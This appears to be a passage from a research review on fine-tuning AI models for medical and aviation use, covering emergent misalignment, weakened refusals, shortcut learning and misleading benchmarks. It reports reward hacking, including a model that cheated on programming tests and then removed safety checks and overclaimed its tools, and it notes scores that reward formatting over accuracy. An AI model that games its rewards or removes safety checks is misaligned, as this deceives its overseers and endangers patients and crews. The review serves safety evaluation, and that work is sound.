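Deleting half the bad answers produced a more misaligned model than correcting a quarter of them, even though deletion left a smaller share of bad answers in the training data. Correct medical answers apparently counteract bad ones much better than general chat does. A hospital that finds errors in its worked answers should correct those answers if it can, rather than just delete them.

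Even a small dataset can cause misalignment if most of its examples are bad. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) used three datasets, each with 5,900 examples of bad advice, on careers, education and cars. Training on 5% of a dataset, about 300 examples, produced roughly as much misalignment as training on all of it, but training on 1% did not. Some examples also had far more influence than others, so two datasets with the same error rate may not be equally risky.

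Ordinary mistakes may be less dangerous than these synthetic ones. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on real human data, including wrong answers to maths problems and vulnerable code. Among the models that stayed coherent, misalignment was below 1%. None of the datasets was medical, but the result is somewhat reassuring for a developer whose experts occasionally make mistakes.

However, a low misalignment rate on standard questions can be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless chat and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when they trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% insecure code and asked it to answer in a coding template, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned. Some misalignment appeared even with 5% insecure code. If most of a flight school's bad answers came from one workshop, that workshop's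 report format might have a similar effect, though nobody has tested this.

Further training on good data may hide misalignment in the same way. Wang and colleagues realigned a misaligned GPT-4o, as measured by their standard questions, with only 35 small updates on correct code. But Dubiński and colleagues still found misaligned answers to coding-style prompts after training on 10,000 harmless chat examples. Rao and colleagues report that apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

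### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse, even when the training data is entirely correct. This problem is separate from emergent misalignment, in which a model gives harmful answers to innocent questions. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals weakened after harmless training, sometimes with as few as 100 examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of refusals in Llama-3.1-8B after standard fine-tuning on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

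Medical training does not always have this effect. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts on 270 harmful instructions to a hospital robot, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. The medical models' rate of ethical violations was 3.4 percentage points lower on average, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.45). Only seven of the 14 did better than their counterparts. These were finished models, whose developers may have added safety training, and Nakao and Takemoto switched off extended reasoning in nearly every model they tested. A developer cannot predict from these results whether medical training will make a new model more or less safe, and has to test it.

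### Which questions to ask before deployment

The table suggests questions for the flight school's model.

| Type of question | Example | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions on distant subjects | How can I make money quickly? | Broad misalignment |
| The same questions in the style of the training data | The money question laid out as a workshop report | Misalignment tied to the training context |
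| Requests for advice in neighbouring fields | How should I store fuel at home? | Harmful advice that weakens with distance |
| Questions that invite deception, flattery or discrimination | What did today's engine test show? (The model has no access to the test.) | Bad behaviour that a general score misses |
| Harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart | Write a sign-off for an inspection nobody did, then for one that took place | Lost refusals, or refusal of legitimate work |

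Scoring each behaviour separately can reveal differences that a single score misses. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on eight standard questions, and in 68% of the pairs at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20 on their scale. Deception was most often the largest difference. Wang and colleagues tested a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning. It scored 0% on their 44 questions, but it was more likely than a non-cheating version to remove safety checks and to give confident answers that required tools it did not have. *SafeTune* (2026) also warns against relying on a single safety benchmark.

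The questions should allow free-text answers. Epifano's models all scored within one point of the original on multiple-choice medical tests, but the judged quality of their written medical advice varied by more than 50 points out of 100. Another language model can judge the written answers if experts check a sample. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a model's verdicts on whether answers were safe for patients matched clinicians' 88.8% of the time.

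The original model should answer the same questions, to show which faults were there before fine-tuning. A copy trained on verified answers to the same prompts would help separate the effect of bad answers from that of fine-tuning itself. Each question also needs many attempts. One of the seafood questions produced misaligned answers only 1.4% of the time, and at that rate 100 answers would have about a one-in-four chance of including none.

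## What specialised training has done to medical models

Years before anyone trained reasoning models on X-rays, image classifiers were relying on clues about which hospital an image came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. It scored an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana. A separate network correctly identified whether an image came from Mount Sinai or the NIH more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients' pneumonia risk by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gave an AUC of 0.861.

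The classifier's ability to detect pneumonia may not have dropped much in Indiana. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. Its score on the two sets combined was higher because telling the hospitals apart also helped it predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues checked this by resampling the training data to vary how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was equally common at both, the classifier did about as well in Indiana as on held-out images. When it was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the held-out score rose without a matching improvement in Indiana.

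During the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. They then swapped the left/right body markers between positive and negative images. A marker typical of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping random patches of the same size had less effect. This demonstrates a shortcut, because the marker changed the prediction while the lungs stayed the same.

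DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a test at another hospital can miss a shortcut. In both of their datasets, COVID-19 patients tended to be positioned differently from other patients, so relying on position would still improve a detector's score on outside images.

### ChexReason

Those classifiers predict without writing any reasoning. For *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model called ChexReason to list the findings on a chest X-ray. They started from MedGemma-4B, a Google model that already had medical training, and took all their training images from the public MIMIC-CXR collection.

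For supervised fine-tuning, the team used 2,000 X-rays with reasoning traces written by Gemini 2.5. They gave Gemini the correct findings but told it to write as if it were working them out itself. Radiologists reviewed 100 sample cases while the team refined these instructions. The team then used another 1,000 X-rays for reinforcement learning with GRPO. The main reward was the number of findings that appeared in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number that appeared in either. If the correct list was pneumonia and edema and the model answered pneumonia and fracture, the reward was one third. The reward also depended on format and length, but not on whether the trace described the image correctly.

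The researchers tested the model on 518 X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford Hospital collection, and 488 from NIH. They scored it with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The F1 score for a finding is high only if the model catches most of the true cases and most of its positive calls are right. Macro-F1 averages these scores over all findings, so a rare finding counts as much as a common one.

The CheXpert test covered 14 findings, but the NIH test covered only nine of them. The middle column of the table therefore averages the CheXpert scores over those nine.

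| Model | CheXpert, 14 findings | CheXpert, nine shared findings | NIH, nine findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma before this training | 0.362 | 0.302 | 0.243 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.282 | 0.264 | 0.299 |
| After reinforcement learning (ChexReason) | 0.346 | 0.274 | 0.243 |
| NV-Reason, a larger project by NVIDIA | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.297 |

Reinforcement learning raised the model's CheXpert score by 23% and lowered its NIH score by 19%, compared with the copy saved after supervised fine-tuning. That copy had scored higher on NIH than the original MedGemma. Berger and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning fitted the model to the benchmark at the expense of performance at other hospitals, and that developers with few resources may do better with carefully chosen supervised examples.

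The finished model was no better than the original MedGemma on either the CheXpert or the NIH test. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the CheXpert score and raised the NIH score, and reinforcement learning then largely reversed both changes.

About two thirds of the 23% gain came from one finding, lung opacity, a general term for a cloudy area. Its score rose from 0.161 to 0.743, but the original MedGemma had scored 0.748. Supervised fine-tuning had probably made the model less likely to report lung opacity, and reinforcement learning reversed that. The NIH test did not include lung opacity. On the nine findings that both tests covered, reinforcement learning raised the CheXpert score by only 0.010.

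One finding, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), also accounts for more than four fifths of the supervised model's improvement on NIH. The model's score for it rose from 0 to 0.416. The later fall was broader, with scores dropping for seven of the nine findings. With only 488 images, though, a few X-rays could noticeably change the score for a rare finding, and Berger and colleagues give no margins of error.

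It is also unclear whether a shortcut caused the fall. The training images did not come from CheXpert, so even the improvement there was on images from a new hospital. But CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR share a labelling scheme, whereas NIH used a different method to extract labels from radiologists' reports. ChexReason may therefore have learned when a CheXpert-style label applies, which is less useful when the labels follow other rules. Berger and colleagues favour this explanation, but also suggest that small models pick up misleading patterns in the images and that Gemini's traces helped to counteract them. Unlike DeGrave and colleagues, they did not alter a suspected cue to see whether the answer changed. They also trained a version on labels without traces but give no NIH score for it, so something other than the traces may have helped.

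On the in-domain check of 500 held-back images from MIMIC-CXR, reinforcement learning raised the macro-F1 from 0.253 to 0.258. A developer who looked only at that score would have had no warning, and would have expected almost no change at either Stanford or NIH.

Berger and colleagues see the same problem in NV-Reason, which scored 0.755 on CheXpert but 0.297 on NIH. They conclude that reinforcement learning itself probably causes the problem when developers apply it to small models and standard benchmarks, but NV-Reason's starting point makes that doubtful.

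NV-Reason began as Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general model that scored 0.062 on NIH. Specialised training raised that score nearly fivefold, to about the level of the best model in the study. A high CheXpert score did not reliably predict the NIH score, but the comparison doesn't show that training made NV-Reason worse at NIH.

### Studies in which reinforcement learning transferred better

By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found in *Med-RLVR* that reinforcement learning had an 8-point lead on unfamiliar health questions. They started from Qwen2.5-3B, a general model.

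The written reasoning may not fully explain the model's performance. The reward was 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a badly formatted response. Partway through training, the model began stating the answer at the start of its traces and explaining it afterwards. When the researchers penalised this, the model revealed the answer early in other ways. It later returned to more ordinary reasoning, but some traces still revealed the answer early.

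In *RARL*, Pham and Ngo (2025) got a similar result with medical images. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B on only 716 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, with rewards for the answer, the reasoning, the format and the length. On their own test set, human evaluators marked 62.8% of the model's final answers correct, compared with 60.8% for a supervised version. The differences were much larger on outside datasets, where GPT-4o mini judged the answers.

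| Outside dataset | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 26.2% | 43.9% |
| SLAKE | 43.1% | 51.6% |
| VQA-Med 2019 | 13.8% | 49.8% |
| Path-VQA | 9.1% | 24.3% |

Several differences between the studies could explain why ChexReason got the opposite result. The number of examples probably isn't the reason, since Pham and Ngo had the fewest. The order of training is a more likely explanation. In their study and in *Med-RLVR*, reinforcement learning replaced supervised fine-tuning, whereas in ChexReason it came afterwards and used more images from the same source. Another 1,000 supervised examples might have lowered the NIH score too, but Berger and colleagues did not test this.

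The supervised models were also trained differently. Zhang and colleagues taught theirs to give only a letter, while ChexReason's learned from full traces. This may account for part of the 8-point difference in *Med-RLVR*, but it doesn't explain Pham and Ngo's results. GPT-4o mini rated their supervised model's reasoning at 67.6%, almost as high as the reinforcement-learning model's 68.9%.

The starting models could matter too. MedGemma had already been trained extensively on chest X-rays, so 1,000 examples may have added little. The other two studies started from general Qwen models, and some of their improvement may not have come from the correct answers, as with the random rewards in maths.

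The most plausible explanation is that the shifts differ in kind. A correct answer means much the same thing in either exam, but an X-ray label depends on how someone decided to turn a radiologist's report into categories, and rewarding a model for matching the labels also rewards it for learning those decisions. Radiologists could test this by relabelling the NIH images under the CheXpert scheme. If ChexReason's disadvantage disappeared, the labels would be the cause, and if it remained, the images would be a more likely cause.

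### Better on exams, sometimes worse on patient records

Most medical language models learn from exam questions or synthetic cases, and exam scores are the usual evidence that the training worked. Ren and colleagues compared 13 medical models with the general models they came from, using eight existing benchmarks and their own MR-Bench, built from 1,000 real hospital admissions.

MR-Bench has two tasks. In one, the model gets a patient's diagnoses, procedures, history and part of the prescription list, and must identify missing medication. The wrong options include drugs that interact dangerously with the right one. In the other, the model chooses which procedures the patient had. Each question has eight options, and more than one can be right. The table shows average accuracy for six of the medical models.

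| Medical model | General model it came from | Existing benchmarks, before → after | MR-Bench, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | Gemma 3 4B | 44.0% → 51.6% | 37.1% → 26.9% |
| m1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6% → 59.8% | 40.4% → 39.1% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6% → 58.4% | 40.4% → 41.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% → 57.8% | 28.5% → 37.3% |
| BioMed-R1-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% → 61.3% | 28.5% → 39.7% |
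| MedS3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% → 58.5% | 28.5% → 43.3% |

Three of the 13 models did worse on MR-Bench than their general counterparts. MedGemma scored about 10 points lower, mostly because it was worse at choosing procedures, although it scored almost 8 points higher on the existing benchmarks. The drop for m1 is small enough to be due to chance. The third model, ClinicalGPT-R1, also did worse on the existing benchmarks, and Ren and colleagues suspect a fault in its published weights. MedGemma is therefore the only clear case of a model that improved on exams but got worse on records.

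The other ten improved, nine of them by at least 23% of their starting scores. All nine were built on Llama models, which had done badly on MR-Bench. HuatuoGPT-o1 gives the best comparison because its developers applied the same approach to two general models. The Llama version gained almost 9 points and the Qwen version less than 1, but the Qwen version still scored higher. Medical training seems to have helped most where the original model was weak.

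Ren and colleagues think that exam-style training data do not reflect the complexity of real records. That is a reasonable explanation for MedGemma's fall, but it fits a missing skill at least as well as a shortcut, and MR-Bench does not separate the two. The benchmark's answer key records what doctors did for each patient, and another choice could sometimes have been reasonable. A score well below 100% therefore doesn't necessarily mean the answers that differed from the doctors' choices were dangerous.

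### Sensitivity to wording

A medical model should give the same diagnosis when someone rephrases the question. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven versions of each exam question: the original, one with the right answer moved to option D, one without option letters, one with Roman numerals, one asking for the three wrong options, one with the right answer replaced by "None of the provided options", and one with no options. The strictest score counts a question only if the model gets all seven versions right.

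| General model → medical model | Average accuracy | Right on all seven versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B → Med42 | 55.1% → 58.0% | 8.9% → 12.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini → MediPhi | 57.1% → 54.9% | 14.8% → 11.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B → MedGemma | 48.6% → 52.1% | 6.3% → 3.3% |

Medical training made one model more reliable and two less reliable. MedGemma became more accurate on average, but its strict score, the share of questions it answered correctly in every version, fell by almost half. One difficult version can heavily affect this score. MedGemma chose "None of the provided options" only 5.9% of the time when it was the right answer, so its strict score could not exceed 5.9%. This weakness may matter little to a hospital that never uses multiple-choice questions.

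*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) compared two medical models that read images, MedGemma and LLaVA-Med, with their general counterparts, Gemma and LLaVA. The models had to detect brain tumours, pneumonia, skin cancer and a type of breast cancer, with 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. The researchers asked about every image in six ways, with and without an instruction to answer in one word.

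On brain tumours, the easiest task, MedGemma's F1 score was 0.83, against 0.70 for Gemma. LLaVA-Med scored 0.25, against 0.66 for LLaVA. Most models were near chance on skin and breast cancer, and McLaughlin and colleagues found no consistent advantage from medical training.

Small changes in wording had large effects on the models' answers. MedGemma got 56% of the pneumonia cases right when "Pneumonia" was the first option and 75% when "No Pneumonia" came first. LLaVA-Med got exactly half right however the researchers phrased the question. It called every X-ray positive with some wordings and every X-ray negative with others, so its answers did not depend on the image.

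Whether MedGemma looked better than Gemma also depended on the instructions, so a developer who tried only one form of question could have reached either conclusion. When told to answer in one word, MedGemma got 68% right, averaged over the four tasks, compared with 45% for Gemma, which refused 22% of the time. Without that instruction, MedGemma refused 38% of the time and got 36% right, while Gemma stayed at 45%.

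McLaughlin and colleagues also tested whether the models knew more than their answers to the short questions showed. They asked each model to describe the image and had GPT-5.1 make a diagnosis from the description. This raised F1 on pneumonia by about 0.10 for the better models but left performance on breast cancer near chance. The breast cancer descriptions apparently contained little useful information, which again looks more like a missing skill than a shortcut.

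### Whether to specialise at all

General models have improved so quickly that some of this specialised training was soon out of date. Qwen3-8B, with no medical fine-tuning, scored 66.0% on the existing benchmarks Ren and colleagues used and 43.6% on MR-Bench. On both, its average score was higher than that of each of the 13 medical models, although MedS3 came very close on MR-Bench.

Much larger general models did better still. On MR-Bench, GPT-5 scored 64.1%, Gemini 3.0 Pro 61.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 58.9%. On *ReMedQA*, GPT-5-mini answered 58.0% of the questions correctly in all seven versions, more than four times the share for the best medical model. Stronger general models have come out since, so the difference has probably grown. All the medical models in these comparisons were small, so the results do not show that medical training is useless for large models.

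A hospital that cannot send records to an outside company may have to run its own model, but it could use a general model instead of a small medical one. GPT-OSS-20B, a general reasoning model that anyone can download, got 43.4% of the *ReMedQA* questions right in all seven versions, compared with 12.9% for Med42, the best of the medical models. GPT-OSS-20B needs more computing power than a model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, but the hospital would not have to collect any training examples.

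Leaving a model untuned also avoids one source of shortcuts. A general model that was never trained on hospital A's records cannot have learned from them that the "portable" mark goes with pneumonia. It could have learned a similar association from public X-ray collections, so the hospital would still need to test it.

The case for specialised training is stronger for images. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read X-rays poorly, but NV-Reason, the model NVIDIA trained from it, did far better on both CheXpert and NIH. MR-Bench and *ReMedQA* contain only text, so their results do not show whether the largest general models read X-rays well enough to make such training unnecessary.

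Before collecting thousands of worked answers, a hospital should try its own cases on the strongest general model it is allowed to use. If it still decides to specialise, it should keep copies of the model from before training and after each stage, and test them all on cases from elsewhere. In the ChexReason study, the copy saved before reinforcement learning did best on NIH, but the in-domain check gave almost no reason to prefer it.

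## What is known from aircraft, air traffic and spacecraft

Aerospace offers less direct evidence about fine-tuned reasoning models than medicine does. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Autonomous Reasoning for Spacecraft Control*, trained one to control simulated spacecraft but tested it only under the conditions it had trained for. The clearest case of an irrelevant detail misleading an aviation system involves an image network. Most language models tested on aviation tasks either had no aviation training or answered without reasoning first.

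### Searching a simulator for failures

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. An image network uses pictures from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A hand-written controller turns those two numbers into steering. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

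Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator. Boeing did not tell the testers at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they could not aim at known gaps. (They later trained their own copy and repeated the tests. The figures below come from that copy.)

For each run, their program randomly chose a time between 6 am and 6 pm, one of six types of cloud, some rain or none, and a starting position up to 2,000 metres along the runway and up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline. The aircraft had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline and then had to stay there until the 30-second run ended. In more than 4,000 runs, it met this requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time.

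A real airport would see different rates, because the program chose early mornings and awkward starting positions as often as easy ones. The runs were more useful for finding out why TaxiNet failed. The researchers plotted its performance against each condition:

- **Time of day.** TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the dim light of early morning.
- **Position.** It did about equally well along the whole runway except between 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where it veered off. The airport map showed another runway crossing there, and the usual markings were missing from the images.
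- **Cloud.** At 8 am it did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky. At 2 pm it did worse under a clear sky.

TaxiNet did very well at noon, so brightness could not explain the afternoon failures. The aircraft's own shadow enters the image shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Cloud makes the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow was responsible, the researchers kept the sky clear and varied only the time of day, first with shadows and then with the simulator's shadows switched off. The erratic afternoon performance disappeared without shadows.

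They also reran the failures they had found, giving the controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate. The controller met the requirement every time, so errors in the network's estimates had caused all the failures.

The shadow test is convincing evidence that the shadow caused the network's errors, because the runway and its markings stayed the same. But the shadow may not have been a shortcut, because the network might have seen too few shadows in training. The researchers also suspected tyre marks on the runway, but found they had a negligible effect.

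### What retraining fixed and what it didn't

Fremont and colleagues then trained new versions of the network on images from the simulator, using the same number of images as before.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of all the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Sample spread evenly over those conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
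| Extra images of the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Broader training data removed the problems with time of day and cloud, but not the problem at the crossing. The new images covered the whole runway, but the difficult stretch was only 150 of the 2,000 metres, so few images showed it. Giving that stretch more weight in training kept the aircraft on the runway, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. The reweighted version also did worse than the other two retrained versions on the rest of the runway.

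Adding failures to the training data could even make the network worse. The researchers trained the network with the 82% score further, each time with 20% more images. More images of ordinary conditions raised the score to 85%. Images from the conditions where the network failed most often left it at 82%, and images of the crossing alone lowered it to 73%.

The new training images came from the same simulator and runway as the tests. The higher scores therefore show that the network had learned more of the conditions in the tests, but they are weak evidence of how it would do at another airport. Fremont and colleagues consider a 14% failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and note that TaxiNet was a prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

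### A spacecraft controller that explains its actions

The same kind of search would suit a spacecraft controller, because a computer can simulate the physics and check the result. Jain and Linares used a simulator for training and ordinary testing, but not to search for conditions in which the controller fails.

Four separate controllers, each for a different problem, were trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small general model. Two of the problems are textbook exercises: bringing a sliding mass to rest at a target, and damping an oscillator that would otherwise keep swinging. The others are raising a spacecraft's orbit and stopping a spacecraft from tumbling. The prompt gives the starting state and the physical limits. The model writes an explanation, then ten control settings.

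For each problem, the researchers sampled 2,000 starting states from fixed ranges, using 1,800 for training and 200 for evaluation. They first used supervised fine-tuning on control settings from conventional solvers and explanations generated to match each starting state, then GRPO. During GRPO, a simulator ran each set of controls, and the reward depended on the resulting motion, the physical limits and the format, but not on whether the explanation was correct.

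The trained models ended close to their targets. The average final error was 0.054 for the sliding mass, 0.039 for the oscillator and 0.034 radians per second for the tumbling spacecraft, which could start at up to 1 radian per second on each axis. Jain and Linares give no average error for orbit raising. In their example, the target orbital energy corresponds to a radius of 1.5, but the plotted orbits end at about 1.7 to 1.9.

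It is hard to tell how much of this success came from GRPO. Rewards rose during training, but the paper gives no final errors for the models after supervised fine-tuning alone. Its text and settings table also differ, for example on whether the model made four or eight attempts at each starting state.

More importantly for shortcuts, none of the reported tests started outside the training ranges. The tumbling tests covered the full range of starting speeds used in training, while the plotted tests of the sliding mass covered less than half of its range. The researchers also did not test a spacecraft with a different mass or shape, a noisy sensor or a faulty thruster.

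In the tumbling task, each prompt states the spacecraft's moments of inertia, which determine how much torque it takes to slow the rotation about each axis. But those values were the same in every case, so a model that ignored them would do just as well in training and in testing. DataAlchemy has the same problem, since a model trained only on "rotate, then shift" could succeed in training without using the instructions. Jain and Linares could test whether their model uses the moments of inertia by changing them in both the prompt and the simulator, then seeing whether it adjusts its torques correctly.

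The model's explanations are not good evidence that it uses the physics. In one example, it gives the spacecraft's initial angular momentum as 0.594, which is roughly the speed of rotation. The figures in the prompt give an angular momentum of about 7.8. The paper's sample expected answer contains the same mistake, so the model probably learned it during supervised fine-tuning. The model also writes that it is using an optimal-control method, but it is only producing numbers like those such a method generated for its training data. The manoeuvre still worked, with a final error of 0.006.

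### When a spacecraft model can go beyond its training data

A fine-tuned model can sometimes do well far outside its training data. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models as Space Systems Controllers*, Zucchelli, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-13B, which does not reason before answering, to bring an unstable mass on a spring to rest. They scored each attempt on the mass's movement and the force used, with lower scores being better, and compared the model's scores with those of a near-optimal controller. After training on 30 example trajectories, the model matched the controller from familiar starting points and scored only 4% higher from points ten standard deviations out. After training on three examples, its score was 59% higher than the controller's from familiar points and about six times as high from distant ones.

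This problem is unusually favourable to a model. The best rule is linear, so a mass twice as far away and moving twice as fast needs twice the force. A model that has learned the rule at short distances can therefore apply it anywhere. The model also received a new reading 20 times a second and could correct its mistakes, whereas Jain and Linares's model wrote all ten control settings at once.

Zucchelli and colleagues trained a model to move a spacecraft from one orbit to another. They included some training trajectories that began partway along the route, because the others converged near the end, where a small error could have taken the spacecraft outside the training data.

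New kinds of manoeuvre are a harder test than new starting points. *Language-Conditioned Safe Trajectory Generation for Spacecraft Rendezvous* (2025) describes a system that turns written commands into paths for one spacecraft approaching another. Its performance "degrades rapidly" when a command calls for a type of behaviour not in the training data. The researchers found that it tended to learn each behaviour as a single unit rather than as parts it could recombine. DataAlchemy's models learned pairs of operations in much the same way.

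### Sounding like an air traffic controller

Learning how an expert talks is easier than learning what the expert would decide. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues tested this in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026), using nine general models with no air traffic training. They transcribed the radio exchanges from a Cessna's flight around San Francisco Bay, gave the models the pilot's side and had them play the controller. In half the conversations, the prompt also included a complete transcript from a different flight.

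The extra transcript brought the wording of the replies closer to the real controller's. ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many words two texts share in the same order, rose by 0.016 on average and improved for eight of the nine models (p = 0.008). But GPT-5.5's ratings of the replies' overall quality, on a five-point scale, rose by only 0.036, which could easily be chance (p = 0.55).

Across all conditions, the judge gave an average of about 4.1 out of 5 for callsign use but only 2.1 for operational correctness. A human expert who scored 180 of the replies gave scores about a point higher but also rated correctness lowest. This supports the overall pattern, although there was only one expert, who could see the judge's scores. The study also covers just one flight, and the judge saw only the replies most similar to the real ones in each condition. With nine models, the study could have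 missed a small improvement in quality.

The models couldn't see the traffic or the weather, as a real controller can, so their low scores for correctness don't show that they used shortcuts. The experiment does show that a worked example can improve a model's style without detectably improving its decisions. Fine-tuning on transcripts might have the same effect, but this study did not test it.

The results also depended on how the researchers ran the conversations. With the longest and strictest prompt, models often answered "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction. Each such reply became part of the conversation and made the next one more likely. When the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with the real controller's, ROUGE-L for this prompt rose from 0.159 to 0.224. A test that always supplies the correct history would therefore have hidden much of the problem.

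Supplying the correct history also led the models to invent more information. The real controller's messages contained wind and pressure readings, and the models began to include such readings in their own replies, with made-up values. Their wording moved closer to the controller's, but their score for avoiding made-up information fell from 2.9 to 2.4.

### Scores that hide the important errors

Average scores can hide poor performance in the most demanding parts of a flight. *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 language models, almost all without aviation training, on predicting an aircraft's next position and attitude. The data were 708 flight segments collected over ten days from two types of light aircraft. A separate comparison by phase of flight covered GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, with several kinds of prompt, and three specialised forecasting models. In cruise and descent,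 average errors were about 7 to 10 on a measure that combines quantities in different units. In climb and approach, the language models' errors rose above 13, but one of the forecasting models stayed below 8, so more accurate prediction was possible in those phases.

Models that write out their reasoning varied widely in accuracy. QwQ-32B had an average error of 9.7, close to the best, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on another model's reasoning traces, had an error of 68.9. The only fine-tuned model, a version of Qwen2.5-14B, had an error of 13.1, compared with 14.1 before fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues do not report that version's results by flight phase, so its small gain could have come entirely from the easy phases.

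Their headline score also gives accuracy a weight of only 60%. The rest depends on whether the answer has all its fields, plausible values and the right format. One model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, had an average error of 484 and gave valid values less than 1% of the time, yet it scored 31 out of 100, with 28 of those points coming from the components other than accuracy. Another model with an error of 35.5 scored 71. If a developer used such a score as a training reward, the model could raise it by learning to complete and format its answers properly, without becoming more accurate.

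Scores can also vary widely between aircraft. On *CAMB*, a benchmark for civil aviation maintenance by Zhang and colleagues, the best model answered 68.9% of multiple-choice questions correctly overall. It scored 82.5% on the mechanical systems of the Airbus A320 but 54.4% on the Hawker 800XP, a business jet. The questions may differ in difficulty, and there is probably more public text about the A320. Either way, a workshop that maintains Hawkers would learn little from the overall score. The best model answered directly, and its counterpart, which reasons before answering, scored 63.4%.

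### What word overlap measures

Each entry in a maintenance log pairs a problem with the repair a mechanic made, which seems ideal for supervised fine-tuning. In *Predicting Maintenance Actions from Historical Logs using Domain-Specific LLMs*, Kumar, Farahat and Gupta (2026) used logs from the University of North Dakota's fleet of training aircraft. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, none of which wrote reasoning traces, to predict the repair from the problem. They kept 2,859 problems that had only one recorded repair and left out 736 that had between 2 and 19. This made the answers easier to score, but it removed the cases where a mechanic has the most to decide.

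The main improvement was in BLEU, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1. For Gemma-3-4B, it rose from 0.041 to as much as 0.078, depending on how much of the data went into training. Leaving aside a penalty for answers that are too short:

BLEU = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the answer that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to p₄ for four-word sequences.

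In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, the recorded repair was "Removed & replaced rocker arm & push rod". The table compares three of the models' answers with an invented one that names the wrong part.

| Answer | Source | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced #1 cylinder exhaust rocker arm and push rod | GPT-4o | 0.09 |
| # Replace cylinder rocker arm and push rod | Gemma before fine-tuning | 0.10 |
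| # Replaced cylinder rocker arm & push rod | Gemma after fine-tuning | 0.54 |
| Removed & replaced rocker arm & oil line | Invented, wrong part | 0.68 |

The first three answers describe the same repair, and GPT-4o's is the most specific. Gemma's score rose more than fivefold because it wrote "replaced" instead of "replace" and "&" instead of "and". The invented answer would leave the damaged push rod in the engine, but it gets the highest score because it copies the first six words of the log entry. Its four shares are 6/8, 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5.

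Much of the improvement in BLEU may therefore come from learning how this fleet's mechanics write. Phi-4-mini's results fit that explanation. Five examples in the prompt raised its BLEU from 0.028 to 0.057, while fine-tuning raised it to 0.042 at most, though the test cases were not identical. Fine-tuning also improved scores for similarity in meaning, but by much less, and those scores don't show whether the repair is safe either.

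An expert or another language model can score the content directly. *KEO* (2025), a system for answering questions about aviation maintenance, uses a language model to rate answers from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness, practicality, safety and clarity. These ratings suit the task better than word overlap, but the overall score is their average, so an answer with 1 for safety and 5 for everything else would get 4.2. A developer should set a separate minimum for safety.

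### Training on every runway

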